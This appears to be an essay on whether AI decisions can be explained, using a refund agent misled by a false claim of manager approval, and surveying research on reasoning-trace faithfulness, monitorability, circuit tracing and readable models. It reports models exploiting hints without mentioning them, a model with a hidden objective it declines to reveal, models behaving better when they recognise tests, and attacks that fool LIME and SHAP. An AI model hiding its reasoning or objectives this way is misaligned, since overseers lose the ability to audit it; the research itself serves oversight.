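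In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned the argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a network can do without passing through readable steps. They calculated upper limits on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. The lower a network's opaque serial depth, the more of a long computation has to appear in the text.

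This helps little with the refund. The agent needed few steps to get from "your manager has approved this" to calling the refund tool, and it could have issued the refund without writing out any reasoning. A longer scheme, such as getting around several spending limits over a month while keeping the accounts consistent, is more likely to leave evidence in the written reasoning.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the argument with a harder version of the hint experiment. The researchers chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. Some hints stated the answer, and others were puzzles that the model could decode only by writing out steps. Among 21,272 traces with puzzle hints, the researchers found only three that plausibly showed neither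 the decoding nor any mention of a hint.

The criterion was lenient. When the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a trace passed if it multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7, even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. Under a stricter rule that required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. The lenient rule may be enough for an auditor, who can still see how the model got 23 when it misstates where the numbers came from. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues at all, which may have led them to mention the clues more often than they otherwise would.

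A second model, OpenAI's o3, then read the problems and traces without seeing the clues. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, which the traces often did not mention. Gema and colleagues' monitor, a newer model, did much worse at detecting answers fitted to a user's preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and reading the trace as well as the answer raised the score by 0.02 at most. The tasks probably account for most of the difference. An honest solution to a hard mathematics problem needs a long derivation, so a trace without one looks suspicious, whereas a politically slanted answer leaves no such gap in its trace. The refund decision is more like the slanted answer, because it is short and a plausible reason for it is easy to give.

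### The shrinking need to write

The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down changes from one generation to the next. The UK AI Security Institute published measurements of this in December 2026, which the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 summarised in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

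This does not conflict with Fan and Xiao's proofs. Any transformer that can't write out intermediate steps will fail at a sufficiently long sequential task, but the proofs don't show that the tasks that matter to an auditor are that long. METR's result is also more than a year old, and it applied to clues that 2025 models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not decode without writing out their reasoning. A newer model such as GPT-6 Astra may be able to.

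Models that no longer need to write out their reasoning may still do so. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that they could stop much more easily than models that depend on the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models already sometimes keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. If the refund agent had decided to pay by the end of the email, the lines about the policy did not affect its decision.

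Training can also break the connection between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, this directly changes the text but may leave the behaviour unchanged. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, describes monitoring reasoning traces as promising but imperfect and fragile. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train traces to "look nice", other things being equal.

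Rewarding only the final result does not solve the problem either. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 experiments such training made traces somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, they mentioned this in their traces less than 2% of the time. An auditor who wants to rely on a trace should therefore ask the developer what the model's training rewarded, and in particular whether it ever scored the reasoning text, because a log of the refund would not contain this information.

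### Do traces help people catch wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested how reasoning traces affect the people who read them. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The problems were hard enough that few could check the answers themselves. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different beside the answers.

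| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| A later explanation arguing that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Later arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the arguments for and against really helped. Their figures are more favorable to traces than their conclusion is. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and no more wrong ones. The gap between acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong ones was 21 points with the trace, 21 with the arguments on both sides, and 6 with the answer alone. The one-sided explanation fits their conclusion better,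 because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Even the trace's 15-point advantage on right answers is barely too large to be explained by chance. In every group, people accepted around half of the wrong answers, so no form of explanation made them good at catching mistakes.

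The participants also rated whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases and the trace in 56.5%. But the one-sided explanations were written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had played no part in solving the problems. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgements were correct, largely because confusing traces made them suspicious and most of those answers were wrong.

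## Can interpretability research establish what a network computed?

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the explanations that looked most helpful came from a model that had not solved the problems. Interpretability researchers study the network's activations instead of its explanations, and these activations exist whether or not any text describes them. The hard part is turning millions of numbers into a testable claim, such as statement (f), that an internal representation of authority raised the probability of the refund.

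### From activations to a graph

Researchers have usually assumed that single neurons are a poor place to start because most respond to several unrelated things. They instead look for features, which are patterns of activation that each tend to occur with one recognisable concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and their method also produced the findings about 36 + 59 and the cosines. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million features, only a small share of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, calls the result a replacement model. To label a feature, researchers read passages in which it is strongly active. If the passages all concern Texas, they label it "Texas".

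For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. Barez and colleagues give the full formula, which adds up contributions across layers. In simplified form it is

A(s→t) = z_s × w(s→t)

Here z_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is how strongly its output raises the input of the target feature t through the network. Suppose a feature for "someone gave permission" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature for "pay". It contributes 2 to the input of "pay". A feature for "spending limit", with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.4, contributes −1.2. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows features as points and these contributions as arrows. Researchers remove the weak arrows and group features with similar labels by hand.

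The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers return to the original model, change some of its activations while it runs and measure the effect:

s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S changed))

In this formula, f is the model, x is the prompt, S is the set of internal parts researchers change, and M is a score such as the probability of the refund call. If suppressing the permission features cut that probability from 0.83 to 0.10, the effect would be 0.73.

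### A diagnosis missing from the prompt

In one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked the model for one other symptom to check, and its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt did not mention.

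In the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition led to a group of preeclampsia features, which led to features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure. Another group of features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely question became whether the patient had lost her appetite, a common sign of gallbladder trouble. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before this test.

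The new question is better evidence than a garbled answer would have been, because suppressing any large group of features might damage a model's output, but random damage would be unlikely to produce a sensible question about the other diagnosis. The model's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so here its explanation matched the mechanistic account.

The medical example is still a single textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking it as a reason to trust models' medical answers without an expert. In another of their cases, a man had breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model asked about chest pain, which would help a doctor distinguish between two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions.

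### How much support a claim has

Mechanistic claims differ greatly in the evidence behind them. For the refund agent, they could run from weakest to strongest as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: some activations differ when an email claims approval | A simple classifier can tell the two kinds of email apart from the activations | The network may not use the difference |
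| Feature label: this feature stands for authority | Researchers have read the texts in which it is active | It may stand for something else, such as formal business English |
| Traced path: the feature contributes to the refund call | An attribution graph | The graph describes the replacement model |
| Path confirmed by intervention | Suppressing the feature in the original model makes payment less likely | The change may disrupt something unrelated, or matter only for this email |
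| Prediction confirmed on new inputs: the feature's activation predicts which other emails the agent will pay | Tests on emails that played no part in the search | Later emails may be of a different kind |

Explaining why the agent paid from one of the first three rows is speculative, as critics sometimes say of all such claims. That criticism is much less fair to the fourth row and wrong for the fifth, where researchers have used the account to make a prediction that could have failed. A claim in the fifth row may still be incomplete, as are most causal claims that courts accept.

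Even in tiny networks, reading information from the activations can be much easier than identifying the parts that produce the answer. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes experiments on a network with 599,296 parameters that adds three-digit numbers. Simple classifiers could read the digits of the answer from its activations perfectly. To find the parts that changed the answer, the experimenter moved activations from one sum to another. The experimenter then settled on a list of candidates and tested them on new sums, where some that had looked convincing failed.

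There is also evidence that interpretability research can achieve the fifth row for language models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to predict whether models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Across tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions, internal features with a demonstrated causal role gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to cause.

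Setting neurons to zero can have a large effect even if they carry no information specific to the input, so the effect alone does not confirm a proposed path. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions also made almost no difference, because their activations hardly varied between questions. The model depended on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about particular capitals, such as Paris. An engineer who tests statement (f) should therefore replace the supposed authority feature's value with its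 value from an email that claims no approval, as well as setting it to zero.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues chose the preeclampsia case because their method worked on it. They report that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor can't choose which decision is disputed, so would more likely than not fail to get an answer.

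The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. If the refund decision passed mainly through an error node, the graph would show that something had contributed but not what it was. The replacement model also lacks some features, which makes negative results ambiguous. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the rhyming word before the second line began in only about half of the poems. In the others, either Claude hadn't planned the rhyme or the replacement model had no feature for the planned word.

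The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. It can follow information from the customer's sentence to the refund call, but it can't explain why attention drew on that sentence more than on the 200-dollar limit. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the signals that direct attention without using a replacement model.

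Interpretability methods are also hard to apply to long prompts and large models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and an agent's prompt can run to thousands of words. Barez and colleagues add that training the replacement features for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of graphics processor time, and the leading models are far larger.

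### One warning flag, two readings

Even when every part of a network is visible, more than one explanation of what it computed can fit. Suppose the shop adds a network of two neurons that raises a flag when the customer's email and the order system differ on whether a manager approved a refund. The first neuron's input starts at 0, with 1 added if the customer's email contains a claim of approval and 1 subtracted if the order system contains a record of approval. The second neuron's input is the negative of the first's. Each neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and multiplies a negative one by 0.1. The network raises the flag if the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

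| Email claims approval | System holds approval | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Yes | No | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| No | Yes | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

One engineer notices that neuron 1 is high only when there is a claim without an approval, and concludes that it detects that case. Another notices that neuron 1 is negative only when there is an approval without a claim, and concludes that it detects that case instead. If each engineer gives neuron 2 the opposite role, both accounts predict the flag correctly in all four cases, but they disagree about which neuron detects a claim without an approval.

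Here an intervention shows which engineer is right. If an email contains no claim and no approval, and we set neuron 1 to −0.1, the second engineer would expect the flag to be raised. But the sum is only −0.1, so the flag is not raised. Setting neuron 1 to 1 does raise the flag, as the first engineer would predict.

In networks with more spare capacity, interventions may not be enough to identify a single explanation. The 159 perfect fits that Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR network had all passed an intervention test that swapped activations between inputs. When they repeated the search on networks of several sizes, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect fit. Choosing the simplest explanation did not reduce the candidates to one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits (sub-networks that reproduce the behaviour)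 in its last few layers alone.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

To say that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect fit for any network that solves it, even under the swapping test.

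The main assumptions are that every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations in each layer, and that each layer has some pattern that produces each possible output. Roughly, if every email leaves its own pattern, someone could write an enormous table with the entry "approved" or "not approved" for each pattern. When a researcher changes an entry, the table can supply a pattern that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The algorithm then fits the network perfectly, but the fit comes from the table, so it reveals nothing about how the network works.

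Sutter and colleagues tested language models on a task in which Kristi and Juana find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm proposed as an explanation first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping between the models' activations and the algorithm, the algorithm fitted the models perfectly even when their weights were still random and they could not do the task. With a linear mapping, which can do little more than rotate the space of activations, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect fit.

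One reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), accepts the theorem but denies that every fit is an explanation. People want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't tried. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A table built for the old cases can't be used to predict what the child will do with arrows. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees nothing about unseen inputs, and Huang and colleagues used only linear mappings in their successful predictions.

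The reply is convincing against the lookup table, but two simple mappings could still both predict well. It also depends on how networks store information. The same paper reports no known case of a large trained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers have found such cases in small networks. An auditor can reasonably assume that linear mappings are enough, but she should commit to using only those before the test emails exist, so that nobody can adjust the mapping to fit them.

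### When competent analysts disagree

In practice, much of the variation comes from ordinary choices of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined GPT-2 small, an old and closely studied model, on a version of the task with the names. It varied seven choices, such as how to score a circuit and what to substitute for the parts outside it, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the computation was spread.

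The measure of disagreement was the chance that two combinations give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_c is the number of combinations that gave statement c, and N is the total number of combinations. F was 73.2%. The most common statement, given by 41% of the combinations, was that the computation happened in the early layers, followed by 28% for the late layers.

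Part of this disagreement arose because some settings select far larger circuits than others. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only the layers in the statement, F fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes gave 38%, so the discovered circuits contained some information.

The circuits might also have been different ways of carrying out the same computation. According to Mahale, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found this when researchers varied the input but kept the task the same. In Mahale's data, however, the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

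The study covered one small model and one task, and about half of its circuits came from a single scoring method. It also examined circuits for a whole task, so its figures don't carry over to attribution graphs for one prompt. It still gives auditors good reason to fix the settings in advance and to report what other reasonable settings would have produced. Swapping the examples for equivalent ones can also change the circuit, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to guarantee stability.

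### Deliberate manipulation and the case for approximation

Mahale imagines honest analysts, but a dishonest company could build a system that produces misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP are feature-attribution methods, which estimate how much each input, such as age or income, contributed to a prediction. They make many altered copies of a case, record the model's predictions for them and summarise the results in a simple formula. *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), describes an attack on both methods. The altered copies often look unlike real people, so a company can train software to recognise them. Its system can then use race to decide real applicants' cases and a harmless factor to decide the altered copies, so LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to the harmless factor.

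The attack dates from a time when auditors mostly worried about small classifiers used in loan and bail decisions. It doesn't work in the same way against researchers who can inspect the whole system and change its activations. Tests that rerun the system are still vulnerable to it, because they also depend on the system behaving the same way in a test as in a real case.

Such failures damaged the reputation of explanations made after the fact. Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that these explanations can still justify beliefs. Human experts often make good decisions and then explain their thinking inaccurately, and people trust them because of their record. Scientists also learn from models they know are simplified. Oh therefore asks that an explanation be true within stated limits, which he calls "bounded factivity", and that it be tested for reliability within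 them. He excludes methods that do no better than random, which studies have found to be true of many popular methods.

Oh defends the use of AI in science and expressly excludes generative models, which matters for a dispute about a refund. If an explanation of a medical model suggests a biological cause, a laboratory can look for that cause in patients, and the explanation is useful even if it describes the model badly. The shop's owner, however, wants to know about the network itself, so an approximate account is useful to her only if somebody has tested it on the network and stated where it fails.

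### Back to single neurons

Replacement models take a lot of resources and add errors of their own, so some researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. Yavuz cites a recent essay in which the interpretability company Goodfire argues that many individual neurons in the MLP blocks are already understandable. Yavuz also cites Arora and colleagues, who found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps in answering questions about cities, states and their capitals. They could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

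If neurons have clear functions, researchers can avoid one source of error, but they still have to find out which neurons mattered. In a demonstration from Goodfire's essay, a model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that required identifying Simba first. After researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons hardly affected it. Yavuz studied how much of such a group is necessary, using similar two-step questions on three smaller models. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

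Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This switched the model's preference to the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did. Usually a few of the 12 were enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. It would therefore be too strong to say that these 12 neurons caused the answer, since different neurons could have had the same effect. The groups also worked on rewordings of the same question but much less well on other questions, so most of these findings remain in the fourth row of the table.

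*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components look much alike for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons do differ between tasks, but are too fine-grained and inconsistent to describe how a model does a task in general.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a problem they don't know about is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude to get higher scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. One supposed bias was rating recipes higher if they included chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data and found the objective, but the fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.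 Anthropic reports that the model tended not to reveal its objective when asked directly.

The successful teams used features, searches of the training data and cleverly designed prompts. Because they had the data as well as the weights, the experiment is better evidence for giving auditors deep access than for interpretability on its own. It also included only four teams, too few to show how often auditors would succeed with either kind of access.

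Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective and traced how the model used it. Features connected with the biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when no bias was relevant. After writing a poem, the model often added a rhyme about its task. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

The results were less clear-cut in the chocolate case, where a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup and the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary recipe features contributed more, apparently because training had tied chocolate directly to recipes. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An intervention can therefore identify a cause that was needed for an output but was not the largest contributor. If suppressing an authority feature stopped the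 refund agent from paying, researchers would still have to check what else had contributed to the payment.

Developers have started to use these methods in the assessments they publish with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising that it was being tested. The model then behaved badly more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising them. The researchers could hardly have established this with prompts alone, because every prompt in an assessment is a test.

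A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no problem, this should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation. The tools have improved since then, but Barez and colleagues cite 2026 research in which AI agents auditing other models gained no clear benefit from current mechanistic tools.

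They advise auditors to state how much of the network they examined. An auditor should report that no circuit for deception turned up among, say, the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that the model has no such circuit. The refund agent's supplier could make a similar statement about customers' nationality. A customer who suspected that her nationality had counted against her would learn more from a rerun with it changed.

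## Can a system be built so that its account is its computation?

The customer who suspects that her nationality counted against her would have less to investigate if the refund procedure fitted on one page, because she could check whether it mentioned nationality. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use readable models like this for serious decisions about people, because such models "provide their own explanations".

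Rudin argues against explaining an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can misrepresent how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS did not use race, and that the formula reflected race's correlation with age and criminal record.

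### A refund rule on one page

Suppose the shop replaces its agent's judgement with this invented scoring rule. The shop pays if a request scores 2 points or more and otherwise refers it to a manager.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The refund is for 200 dollars or less | 2 |
| The order system holds a manager's approval for this order and amount | 2 |
| The warehouse has received the goods back | 1 |
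| The customer has had more than three refunds this year | −1 |

The customer who asked for 900 dollars had sent the goods back, so she scores 1 and her request goes to a manager. Anyone with a log of the four inputs can repeat the decision by hand. The table also shows how the rule handles cases that have not come up yet. Without an approval, a refund above 200 dollars can never score more than 1, so it is never paid. Hundreds of clean reruns of the agent could not establish that, because they covered only one email.

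The table does not show why each condition has the points it does. If an algorithm learned the points from past refunds, the −1 may reflect a manager's distrust of certain customers. But the customer can see the −1 and dispute it.

Such an algorithm looks for the model f that minimises

(share of past cases f gets wrong) + λ × (number of conditions in f)

With λ at 0.01, it adds a condition only if that cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, but an algorithm called CORELS completed it in under a minute on data from Broward County, Florida. Its model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that its error rates on this data were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1%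 of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

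Most of Rudin's evidence comes from data already in tables with meaningful columns, and for such data it is convincing. She concedes that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, and that readable models take more expertise to build. An email is more like a photograph than a table. The shop bought a language model because no short list of conditions can interpret everything a customer might write. It could use a readable model if it made customers fill in a form instead, but that would be less convenient, mostly for customers whose problem doesn't fit the form. Rudin also suggests requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would replace the general argument with a measurement.

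### A language model that translates and a program that decides

Some researchers have a language model read the text and leave the reasoning to conventional software. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model turn each question into a short program with comments, which a conventional interpreter ran. One question said that Rob takes two hours to shingle a house and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that. In an ordinary reasoning trace, the model wrote "2 * 2 + 40 = 80 + 40 = 120 minutes". With the new method, it wrote a program that converted Rob's time to 120 minutes, doubled it and added 40, and the interpreter returned the right answer, 280 minutes.

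The model was OpenAI's Codex, which the company withdrew in March 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3% on school mathematics problems. It fell from 72.5% to 63.0% on questions that depended more on general knowledge, partly because Codex made syntax errors in a logic language that was rare in its training data.

The program produces the answer, but it can still contain errors. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model answered correctly using a program whose comments included the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Although the execution can be inspected, Lyu and colleagues describe the translation stage as "still opaque".

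*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) splits each step of reasoning between two language models, with no outside solver. One model picks statements from the supplied text by number, so it can't invent any. The other is given only those statements and writes what follows from them. Because it isn't given the question, it can't work backwards from a convenient answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the cosine example. A final model must answer from the last conclusion, since it is given little else.

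This design guarantees a record of which statements each conclusion came from, but not that the conclusion follows from them. In the refund case, the first model might select the customer's sentence and the policy's rule on approvals, and the second might conclude that the refund has approval. An auditor could see which two statements led to the mistake, but not why the second model mistook the customer's claim for an approval.

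### How "approved = true" got into the program

Suppose the shop adopts the solver design. The policy becomes two lines of logic:

pay(r) ← amount(r) ≤ 200
pay(r) ← approved(r)

The email arrives, the language model writes "amount = 900, approved = true", and the solver returns "pay". The shop can inspect every step after the model's line, but the mistake is in that line, which came out of a forward pass like any other text. To find out why the model wrote "true", the shop needs the same reruns and interventions as before, which are now easier to run because the disputed output is a single word.

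*Logic-LM* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, whose reasoning is said to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition confuses whether the solver's steps are faithful with whether they answer the original question. If the question is mistranslated into a formula, the steps are still a faithful account of how the system got from that formula to its answer, but the answer is to a different question.

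Later work has concentrated on the translation. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes programs that fail to run, which software detects immediately, from programs that run but encode the wrong meaning. In the legal texts studied in *Know Your Limits* (2026), translation was the main bottleneck, and models sometimes added assumptions that the text did not support. Language models working without a solver scored higher than solvers, but partly by relying on such assumptions. Solvers often answered that a conclusion did not follow because a linking premise had not been stated. In the refund example, that answer would have been correct, since "approved" follows from the email only if one assumes that what customers write is true.

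*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks translations without using another language model to judge them. It derives reference formulas from a linguistic analysis of the original sentence, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. This should catch a dropped "not" or a confusion of "some" with "all", but it would probably not catch the error in the refund case, which was to store as fact the customer's claim that a manager had approved. A formula stating that a manager had approved is a good translation of her sentence.

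The remedy, as for the approval field in a log, is to let only the order system write "approved". The language model can write "customer_claims_approval = true", which triggers no payment.

The timing of the translation also matters. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a language model translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A conventional program then checks each action against the rules. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. The shop's manager could read such rules before the first customer wrote in, and correct them once for all customers. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) recommends this kind of review by experts, although the best models' formulas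 in that paper already performed about as well as hand-made ones.

The facts of a particular case can't be prepared in advance in this way. *PL-Guard* (2026), a filter for language models' replies, also translates its policy into logical rules beforehand. But one of its rules applies when a request is harmful and the reply contains harmful instructions, and the system has to determine both from each conversation.

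### Concepts that carry more than their names

The shop needs a neural network to determine whether a customer's photograph shows a broken lamp, because no database contains the answer. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that must assign values to named concepts, such as "broken" or "missing part", before it produces a decision. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions. An encoder g turns the photograph x into concept values ĉ = g(x), and a function f turns those values into the decision ŷ = f(ĉ). If f is simple, the concept values seem to give the reasons for the decision, for example that the shop pays because the lamp is broken.

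The values may contain information that their names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network learns to give "broken" a value of 0.97 for cheap broken lamps and 0.91 for expensive ones, and f grants a refund only above 0.95. A reader sees "broken: yes" in both cases, but the refund depends on the lamp's price, which is encoded in the second decimal place. Leakage also interferes with corrections. A manager who changes 0.91 to 1 because the lamp is plainly broken unknowingly erases the information about its price.

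*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a condition for leakage about the task:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Here I measures how much information one quantity gives about another, Y is the right decision, C_i is the true label for concept i, and Ĉ_i is the network's value for it. Accurate concepts are therefore not enough, because a network can identify every broken lamp correctly while its concept values still carry information about the price.

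*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether models decide only through their concepts. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a ship may carry the labels of a frog, and retrains the models. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that decided only through its concepts should do no better than chance. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts fell to about chance, but one design, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate as before.

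Allowing only "yes" or "no" would remove the second decimal place from the lamp example. But ten yes-or-no concepts can still form 1,024 patterns, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that such concepts reduce leakage without eliminating it. The restriction can also reduce accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that leakage can be useful. That may be reasonable for someone who wants good predictions, but leakage is bad for the customer, who was given "broken: no" as the reason for a refusal.

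A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and measured almost no leakage in one of them, ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts its answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Proofs that need no history

People can accept some results without knowing what the network that produced them computed. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the result means that computing a quantity called the permanent of a square table of numbers soon takes an impractical number of steps as the table grows. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the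 Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what journals normally require.

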